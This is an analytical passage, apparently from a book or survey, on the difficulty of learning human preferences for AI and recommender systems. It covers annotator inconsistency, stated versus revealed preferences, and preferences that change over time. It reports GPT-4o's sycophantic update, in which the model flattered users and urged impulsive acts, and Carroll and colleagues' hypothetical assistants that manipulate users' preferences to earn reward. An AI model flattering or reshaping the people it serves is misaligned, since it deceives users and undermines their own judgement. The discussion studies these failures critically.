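In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the assumption, shared by all these methods, that an annotator's answer reflects a preference. They draw on research going back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. Psychologists have also found that people often construct a preference when asked for one,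 using whatever considerations come to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers by how much they like them, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's own ratings.

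By this criterion, 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. The rate for PRISM is unclear, because it was 19.9% of 683 pairs in the main analysis but 54.9% of 43,933 pairs in a robustness check that used the same similarity threshold.

The PluriHarms figure also includes reasonable differences in ratings. The researchers judged that four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in ways that ought to affect the ratings, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic detail. More than half of the inconsistent ratings come from these four pairs. On the other three pairs, whose prompts the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

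Even the equivalence of the paired prompts is open to question. One pair asks for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. The first prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while the second asks for a plan to maximise power output with the automatic shutdown suppressed. On average, people rated the first prompt 15 points more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the difference as one of framing, but some annotators may have thought the prompts revealed different intentions.

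The strongest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases into four types of response:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Cases | Example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
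| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or a badly designed task | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | 1 | An answer agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

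These proportions describe only people who had already contradicted themselves, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also depends on what the researchers could imagine someone caring about. They labelled all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a plausible preference behind the ratings. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings, and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

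Consistency doesn't prove that a rating is valid. One annotator may always understand "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each would be self-consistent, but a reward model trained on their ratings would still combine ratings of two different qualities.

The free-hour user is hard to place in this scheme. Their choices are too regular to be non-attitudes. The choices may reflect constructed preferences, if the user thinks of learning in the morning and relaxation at night, or two genuine preferences that apply at different times. Ghafouri and colleagues say that training can be defensible when somebody prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, because this may show a weak preference. They distinguish this from variation that tracks features the system shouldn't learn, such as wording or order. A designer must decide whether the hour is a relevant consideration or a frame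 before applying that distinction here.

### Who disappears when inconsistent annotators do

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by 13.2 points. If they are right, a developer could change what a chatbot refuses to do just by setting a standard of consistency for annotators.

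Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more consistent and the less consistent half of the annotators. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half the gap, or 6.6 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts. But drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11, so some of the changes may come from using a different group of annotators, regardless of their consistency.

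This analysis, which does not use the 15-point criterion, sorts the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measures how much each person's ratings vary within a theme. It then divides that variance by the variance expected for the same number of prompts picked at random from all those the person rated. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

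The ratio can penalise annotators who consider context. Five prompts about self-harm might range from a parent's question about which items to lock away to a request for dangerous instructions. An annotator who considers the whole subject harmful might rate every prompt 90, for a variance of 0 and a perfect ratio. Another might rate them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to their apparent purpose, for a variance of 800. If the second annotator's ratings vary about as much across the whole dataset, their ratio is about 1, and the method treats them the same as someone with no views, even though they judged each prompt carefully.

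In the same example, the first annotator's average is 90 and the second's is 50, which shows how the filter could make ratings harsher. Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm ratings, and concluded that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive. Some of them may be, but annotators who distinguish between prompts on the same theme would produce a similar pattern, and the ratio cannot separate the two groups.

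Excluding annotators also seems to be the wrong remedy for much of the inconsistency. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, personal characteristics left some of the variation in the ratio unexplained. Differences between themes accounted for about half of that remaining variation, and differences between annotators for about a tenth. Most annotators rate some themes more consistently than others, so excluding an annotator also discards their consistent judgements.

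Ghafouri and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering leads to better reward models. Their main recommendation is to test the data by showing annotators some items twice. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They note that repeating items would identify people who answer at random but would not separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

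### Asking the same moral question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran a more extensive test of this kind. They asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Each session had 60 questions, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered.

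The researchers analysed answers from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. For each repeated question, they counted how often a person departed from the answer they gave more often. On three questions where nearly everyone agreed, this happened at most 1% of the time. On questions that divided people, it happened about 10–14% of the time, although the paper's summary gives the range as 10–18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study never changed their answer to a repeated question.

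These rates are higher than they may appear, because nobody can depart from their own more frequent answer more than half the time. A person who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would depart from it about 41% of the time on average, so a rate of 14% is about a third of what guessing would produce.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the questions that divided people, participants also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people changed their answers more often when the model gave the two patients similar scores.

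The Bradley–Terry model handles this kind of inconsistency well because it predicts that choices between nearly equal options will vary. But the free-hour user departs from their more frequent answer in a quarter of the choices between series and reading, and anyone who knows the time can predict every choice. A developer who sees only the rate of inconsistency cannot tell whether a user finds the options nearly equal or responds dependably to circumstances.

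Boerstler and colleagues also compared whole patterns of judgement by fitting a model to each session and using it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The difference is small, but the comparison is uneven because the models of different people used data from all their sessions. Even a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule reached only 88.6% agreement between sessions, so real changes in a person's judgements account for closer to 9 points of disagreement than 20.

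Some participants may have been indifferent between similar patients, in which case choosing different ones on different days is consistent. Boerstler and colleagues accept this but point out that the choice still matters to the patients. They also note that we learn most about how a person weighs one feature against another from difficult cases. A developer who discards those cases because the answers vary would lose the most useful evidence for the model.

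For high-stakes decisions such as who gets a kidney, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same questions on different occasions. This would help with the free-hour user only if the sessions took place at different times of day. If all ten sessions were in the evening, the user would choose a series every time, and their preference would look stable.

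## When what people say and what they do disagree

Suppose the free-hour user tells the system that they want to read more and watch less, then picks a series that evening as usual. The designer now has a stated preference for reading and a revealed preference for the series. Companies that recommend posts and videos rely mostly on behaviour, partly because users click and scroll for hours but seldom answer surveys. Whether relying on behaviour serves users well depends on why their words and actions disagree.

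### A user with two systems

One explanation is that people often act on impulse. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a host who watches a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest was eating without thinking and hopes someone will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely have refilled it. The platform in their model also wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only their engagement, meaning how long they stay.

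In the model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos, and two systems inside the user share control. The impulsive system reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to that system, the user moves straight on to the next. If it doesn't, the reflective system decides whether to stay. The reflective system looks ahead and also decides whether to open the platform at all.

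Two probabilities describe the content. Its span, q, is the chance after each item that further items still have value to the reflective system. Its moreishness, p, is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system, which leads the user to continue to the next one. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective system until that value runs out, and nothing afterwards. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value they would have gained by doing something else.

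A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. After each item, there is a 1 − q chance that the reflective system has had enough, so the wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net gain of v − W. From then on, only the impulsive system keeps the user there. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p<sup>2</sup>, and so on. These chances add up to an average of p/(1 − p) extra items, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. The totals are:

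Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected reflective utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second total is negative, the reflective system foresees this and the user stays away, so both totals become 0.

When p = 0, content with a longer span and the same value per item produces longer sessions and happier users, so a platform could reasonably treat engagement as a sign of satisfaction. To see what happens otherwise, suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The user then wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

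| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Extra items | Session length | Reflective utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 (if the user visits) |

Between p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the session grows from 6 items to 14 while reflective utility falls from 4 to −4. But a far-sighted user would not make the visit in the last row. As the platform made its content more moreish, sessions would grow to 10 items at p = 5/6, where reflective utility reaches zero. Beyond that point the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues see the same pattern in people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

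The platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether it is improving its content or just making it harder to put down, because swapping p and q in the formula doesn't change the distribution of session lengths. Suppose each wanted item is worth 4. A user with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 has the same distribution of session lengths as a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, and both see six items on average, but the first user's reflective utility is 14 and the second's is 2.

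The model doesn't imply that platforms should make their content as easy to leave as possible, because moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, reflective utility rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5, even though the user then sees an average of one unwanted item per session. Engagement can also be a misleading measure of utility when nobody acts on impulse. For example, a platform could replace a short instructional video with a long series that explains the same thing. If that raised q to 0.9 and lowered v to 1.3, with p = 0, the session would double to 10 items but reflective utility would fall from 5 to 3.

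### The judgement built into the model

The finding that long sessions can be bad for users depends on which preferences the model uses to measure utility. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual ones and the impulsive system as an obstacle. The model therefore assigns no value to a ninth video that the reflective system doesn't want, even if the user laughs at it.

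A designer who disagreed could accept the same facts about the user's behaviour and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose the designer valued the impulsive system's enjoyment of each extra item at 1.5. After subtracting the cost of 1, each extra item would add 0.5 to the user's welfare. The session at p = 0.9 would then be worth 9.5, and the one at p = 0.5 would be worth 5.5.

The assumption is easier to accept for someone who scrolls past midnight and regrets it every morning than for someone who enjoys gossip but thinks a serious person wouldn't. The model also doesn't identify which of the free-hour user's choices are impulsive. That user has time to think when picking an evening activity, and nothing in the record shows that the impulsive system made the choice.

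Kleinberg and colleagues propose that platforms use surveys to find out how moreish their content is. One method is to ask people how long they want to spend and compare this with how long they stay. If users want 5 items and see 14, the 9 extra items imply that p = 0.9. Another is to ask people after each session how satisfied they are. If p is higher than q, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer, and if p is lower, it eventually rises. Both methods assume that the reflective system answers the survey.

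### Limits that people set for themselves

Some evidence of inner conflict comes from actions rather than words. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people limit their future screen time. People who expected to use their phones exactly as much as they wanted wouldn't need a limit, but the option reduced use substantially. A summary of the research by the think tank Brookings, *Digital addiction*, describes a 2020 experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, covering six platforms. The researchers also offered temporary payments for using social media less.

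Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. If the estimate is right, platforms that treat all use as wanted and critics who treat it all as compulsion are both mistaken, though the critics are wrong about a larger share of it.

They also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. This weakens one of the more hopeful features of the two-system model, that users leave once a platform becomes bad for them. A user who thinks p is 0.5 when it is 0.9 will expect to gain 4 from each visit but will lose 4 instead. That user might keep returning for a long time, and the platform would record only long sessions.

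Setting a limit on one's own use is a choice, so a designer who trusts only revealed preferences still has to decide between that choice and the later wish to exceed the limit. Calling the wish a self-control problem favors the earlier choice. That choice could be mistaken, for example if the person didn't foresee that a friend would need to talk that night. But a limit is better evidence of what someone wants than a complaint in a survey, because the person gives something up by setting it.

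### Asking Twitter users which tweets they want

What people say and what they do may also conflict over what they see rather than how long they look at it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted behaviour, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes.

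In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second list is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. The users then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

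Overall, users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). For political tweets, they preferred the recent ones by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so what users said differed from what they did mainly on politics, and only modestly. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations.

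Milli and colleagues then simulated a system that follows what users say they want. From about 20 tweets per user, they selected the 10 that the user said they most wanted. This selection contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's. But the reduction in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The selection also included fewer tweets from people the user disagreed with.

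A designer who switches from behaviour to statements would therefore solve one problem and perhaps worsen another. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of non-hostile tweets, which greatly reduced attacks without showing users more from their own side. The researchers based this rule on their own view of what is good for public debate, not on anything users had said they preferred. The simulation had only 20 tweets per user, about half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets might get different results. For example, users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if there were more of them.

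Different behaviours can also give conflicting evidence about preferences. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of the same platform, by then called X, in autumn 2024. They asked users about their values, such as tradition or care for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed and −0.15 with those the algorithm promoted.

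The posts that people liked or reposted tended to match their stated values, but the posts they replied to did not. The correlation for likes was 0.25 among Democrats and 0.22 among Republicans, but for replies it was −0.07 and 0.06. People often reply to argue, and X's algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with a post may be causing the algorithm to show them more like it. Their evidence for this is thin. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if 6.8% of these were replies, as among engagement events generally, there were only about 65. If the suggestion is right, though, much of the conflict between words and behaviour on X comes from the company's decision about which behaviour to count.

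### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on what happens when a system follows people's ideals. The researchers asked 898 people to rate 52 news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one model to predict the actual ratings and another to predict the ideal ratings, each from a person's reactions to other articles. The model trained on ideal ratings was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal.

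They then gave 6,488 new people an article chosen by one of the two models or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles. The figures below are average ratings on a seven-point scale, except for those in the first row.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
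| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more per month for the service. Khambatta and colleagues conclude that users and companies could benefit if algorithms learned what each person is striving for.

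The title of their article is stronger than these results justify. People enjoyed the ideal articles less, so whether they were better off depends on whether the right measure is enjoyment or a feeling of improvement. The second measure also resembles the question used to train the model. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably rate such an article as ideal beforehand and as beneficial afterwards, whether or not it helps them. Checking later whether people remembered the tips or acted on them would be a more independent test.

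The experiment also compares two kinds of statement, because participants reported their actual preferences too, in a rating. The difference in clicks shows that these ratings were related to behaviour. But the alternative to the recommended article was one picked at random from ten, not a return to browsing, and 60% chose the random article over the one that matched their ideals. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article, which allowed a fair comparison of reactions, but on a real platform people get no benefit from articles they don't open.

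### Written instructions against past choices

When people delegate decisions to an AI agent, they can tell it what they want or let it learn from what they have done. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested which works better for choices between lotteries. Their 267 American participants first made 13 choices, then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They could look back at their choices while writing, and their bonus could depend on what the agent did.

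The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's past choices and another copy the instructions, then had both predict the participant's choices in 13 new problems. The copy with past choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with instructions 71%, a difference of less than half a problem out of 13. A copy given no information about the participant was right 65% of the time. Two past choices from the more difficult problems were enough to match the instructions' accuracy.

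Poor wording seems to explain most of the gap. Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions from each participant's choices, and an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own. Written instructions can therefore carry about as much information as the choices, but people find such instructions difficult to write. However, Claude was describing what people had done, which may not be what they wished they had done.

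The agent with choices had its greatest advantage over the agent with instructions for people whose decisions were inconsistent with expected utility theory. The researchers counted how many times, from zero to four, each participant showed patterns like those Allais described. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none. Each additional pattern was associated with a fall in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices.

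The test favours revealed preferences because it uses later choices as the correct answers. A participant might regret some early gambles and write "always take the safe option", then gamble again when the new problems appear. The agent that followed the instructions would get a low score, although it did what the participant asked. If participants instead saw both agents' decisions and said which they endorsed, the test would tend to favour stated preferences. This may not matter much for small lotteries, since people have little reason to be torn about them. Ellis and Huang recognise that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good is involved, and leave those cases to future research.

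Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% chose that agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most followed their beliefs about which agent would do better, but these beliefs were often wrong. These results suggest that many users don't know whether their words or their behaviour would predict them better, so designers may not be able to resolve the conflict by asking users which to trust. Users could still have good reasons for wanting an agent to follow their words.

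The researchers also gave an agent both the instructions and the record, and looked at cases where the two pointed to different choices. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from training, because Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts more emphasis on users' stated goals, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, two people who supply the same instructions and record could get different decisions because they use different companies' products, even if neither company ever decided how much weight to give a user's words.

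### When users approve of the wrong thing

People can give their opinion as impulsively as they click. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

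OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reactions. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

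In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is OpenAI's own account, and because the update combined several changes, it doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. But it does give a plausible example of how a designer can go wrong while listening to what users say. A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but it records how a user feels about an answer when they read it. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy hearing that the idea is brilliant and learn only months later that it wasn't.

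OpenAI's account also shows that the company itself decided the users' approval was misleading. It judged the update against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. The account cites no study in which users changed their minds about the answers they had liked. OpenAI writes that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages rash decisions, so the company was probably right about this case. But under the same principle, it could also overrule users who simply like a warmer tone.

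### Reasons to doubt what people say

Even careful statements can be poor guides to what someone wants. One reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The user with a free hour may say they want to read more because it sounds better than wanting to watch television.

None of the studies described here measures how much this bias affects its results. Khambatta and colleagues' question about what people would ideally read seems especially open to it. In the Twitter study, people mostly rejected attacks on their own political side. If they had only wanted to appear fair-minded, they should have rejected attacks on both sides. A wish to look tolerant therefore doesn't fully explain their answers, though a wish to look good may still have shaped them.

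People also leave things out of their instructions. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it. The request differs from what the traveller wanted only because it was incomplete. Past bookings would probably have revealed the traveller's dislike of long layovers, and a follow-up question could have done so too.

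The hardest cases involve sincere aspirations that people don't act on. The customers Milkman and colleagues studied ordered documentaries and then left them unwatched for longer than action films. A service that responded by recommending only documentaries would serve the person the customer hoped to become, but might leave the customer with nothing they felt like watching. A service that stopped recommending documentaries would treat every failure to follow through as proof that the wish was never real, even though many people who fail to exercise do want to be fit.

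A designer can sometimes distinguish these explanations by giving people a way to act on what they say. If the free-hour user says they want to read more, the system could offer a setting each morning that removes series from that evening's suggestions. A user who only wanted to sound cultured would probably leave it off. One who meant they wanted to read at weekends could turn it on for Saturday and Sunday. But a user who turns it on every morning may ask to turn it off every evening, and would then have acted on both preferences. The designer would still need to decide how easy the setting should be to undo.

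## Preferences that change over time or under the system's influence

A person can hold a consistent ranking at every moment and still disagree with their earlier self. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. If he signs up now, he can never opt out. He wants to sign up, but he expects that by retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Fernando understands the offer, so a designer won't find an error to correct at either age.

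The methods for dealing with inconsistent choices are little help here. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves charity and the children unranked, because Fernando would choose charity at one time and the children at another. The free-hour user's two rankings both return every day, so that user can compare them and look for a compromise, but Fernando's younger self will no longer exist when his older self wants the money back. In a similar case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a young Russian nobleman signs away land he will inherit, because he expects to lose his ideals.

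### Which self to satisfy

One option is to follow the present self, who is making the decision. This seems right for Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters, who wanted for years to be a musician but has lost all interest in it and now wants to study physics. If a band and a university both offer her a place, few people would tell her to join the band because she wanted that for longer. But if Blandine may ignore her younger self, the retired Fernando could claim the same right, and joining the scheme would take that right away from him.

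The present self can also make poor decisions about a distant future. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and receive a free trip to a theme park full of extreme rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. A designer could instead follow the preferences of the later self who lives with the result, or those of the self at the end of life, who has the most experience to look back on but the least time left to benefit.

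In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew recommends that a person treat themselves as a collective of selves with different values. Each self scores the possible outcomes, and the person chooses by a weighted average of those scores.

Suppose the tastes of the user with the free hour change over three years instead of a day, and the user must pick one subscription for the whole period. The scores out of 10 are invented.

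| Subscription | User in year 1 | User in year 2 | User in year 3 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-books | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Series | 2 | 10 | 4 | 5.3 |
| Live sport | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Mixed package | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

The present self picks e-books, next year's self picks series, and the self at the end picks live sport. If the three selves get equal weight, the mixed package wins, although none of them ranks it first. If the present self gets more than 60% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, e-books win. The outcome therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew spends the second part of his book on how to set them.

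Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out such an average, because the average uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. But the scores must then mean the same thing for every self. If the user is more enthusiastic about everything in year 1, a 10 from that year might reflect a preference no stronger than a later 7.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand, and some change what people value. Becoming a parent may do both. Someone facing such a choice may be unable to fill in the later columns of the table. They could ask people who have been through it, as Pettigrew has done while deciding whether to adopt a child. He found that parenthood had changed the values of some of his friends and colleagues, but that doesn't tell him whether it would change his.

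Sometimes a choice also changes the values by which the person will later judge it. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. Her current values suit conservation better, but police work would probably lead her to value conformity more, and she would then be happy in the police. She is likely to approve of whichever job she takes, so her later approval gives her no reason to prefer either. Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel, would regret either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

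### When the system causes the change

Designing a system to serve a person's later preferences also gives it an incentive to influence what those preferences become. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then end up eating badly and feeling satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

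To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of decisions over time, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, each action changes the state of the world and earns a score from one fixed reward function. In theirs, an action can also change the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

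In their simplest example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each showing at 100, and he returns to his original state if the system does nothing. Suppose the original Bob scores doing nothing at 0, and the system shows him conspiracy theories ten times in a row. The total is −1,000 by his original scores, −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by the scores he holds at each step, and 1,000 by the scores he holds at the end.

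Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that a designer might use.

| Standard | Whose scores count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores later |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores what they wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, and can still reward influence |
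| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if their preferences develop as they would have without the system | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, with no regard for the future | Rewards influence that pays off at once |
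| Privileged reward | Those of one version of the person that the designer picks | Somebody must justify the pick, and it can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Those of every version the person could become | Often permits only inaction |

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences removes any reason to change him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the system would try to draw him back in.

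A system that serves a person's initial preferences can turn them into someone who rejects those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although by then he scores every step at −10. Scoring by the preferences he would have had without the system has the same effect, since he would have kept the ambition. Using a privileged reward also has this effect if the designer chooses the ambitious Derek's, and an informed-desire account could as well.

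Making the system short-sighted solves only part of the problem. Under real-time reward, influencing Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead would leave him alone. But the same system would always choose clickbait, which attracts users now and makes them distrust its recommendations later. A system that looks further ahead can take that distrust into account, but it also has more time to gain reward by changing people. Carroll and colleagues prove this for simple cases with two cognitive states, where a person who enters the second cannot return to the first. If the influenced person's average score is higher than any the uninfluenced person could reach, then influence earns more real-time reward over a long enough period.

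Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome. But Bob's original self rejects every showing, so the system can only do nothing.

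Doing nothing is a good answer for Bob, but perhaps only because the story is about conspiracy theories. If a coach could instead get somebody who hates exercise to enjoy it, the scores could be the same, yet many people would want the coach to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not determine which standard is right, even when the designer knows every reward function and how each action would change the person.

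These examples show that every standard can fail, but not how often it would with real people. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their comparison with existing systems is more worrying, because recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble real-time reward, and chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers resemble final reward. Such a chatbot can do well by flattering people into approval, as GPT-4o may have done. These comparisons simplify how developers train the systems, so they identify an incentive rather than a measured effect.

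### Why later approval is weak evidence

A company whose system has changed its users' preferences might defend the change by saying that the users are glad of it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a similar defence of nudges, which steer people's choices without removing options. Suppose a government nudges him into adopting a child when he would rather stay child-free. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test of making people better off by their own judgement. Yet the government steered him towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would change what he wanted.

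The philosopher Elizabeth Harman calls the underlying argument "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It works well for someone deciding whether to get off the sofa and go for a run, but it fails for Deborah, who is deciding when to become pregnant. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty, but there will be no risk if she waits three months. A child conceived later would be a different child, so if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has and be glad she didn't wait. Her gladness would be sincere and well informed, but expecting it is a bad reason not to wait.

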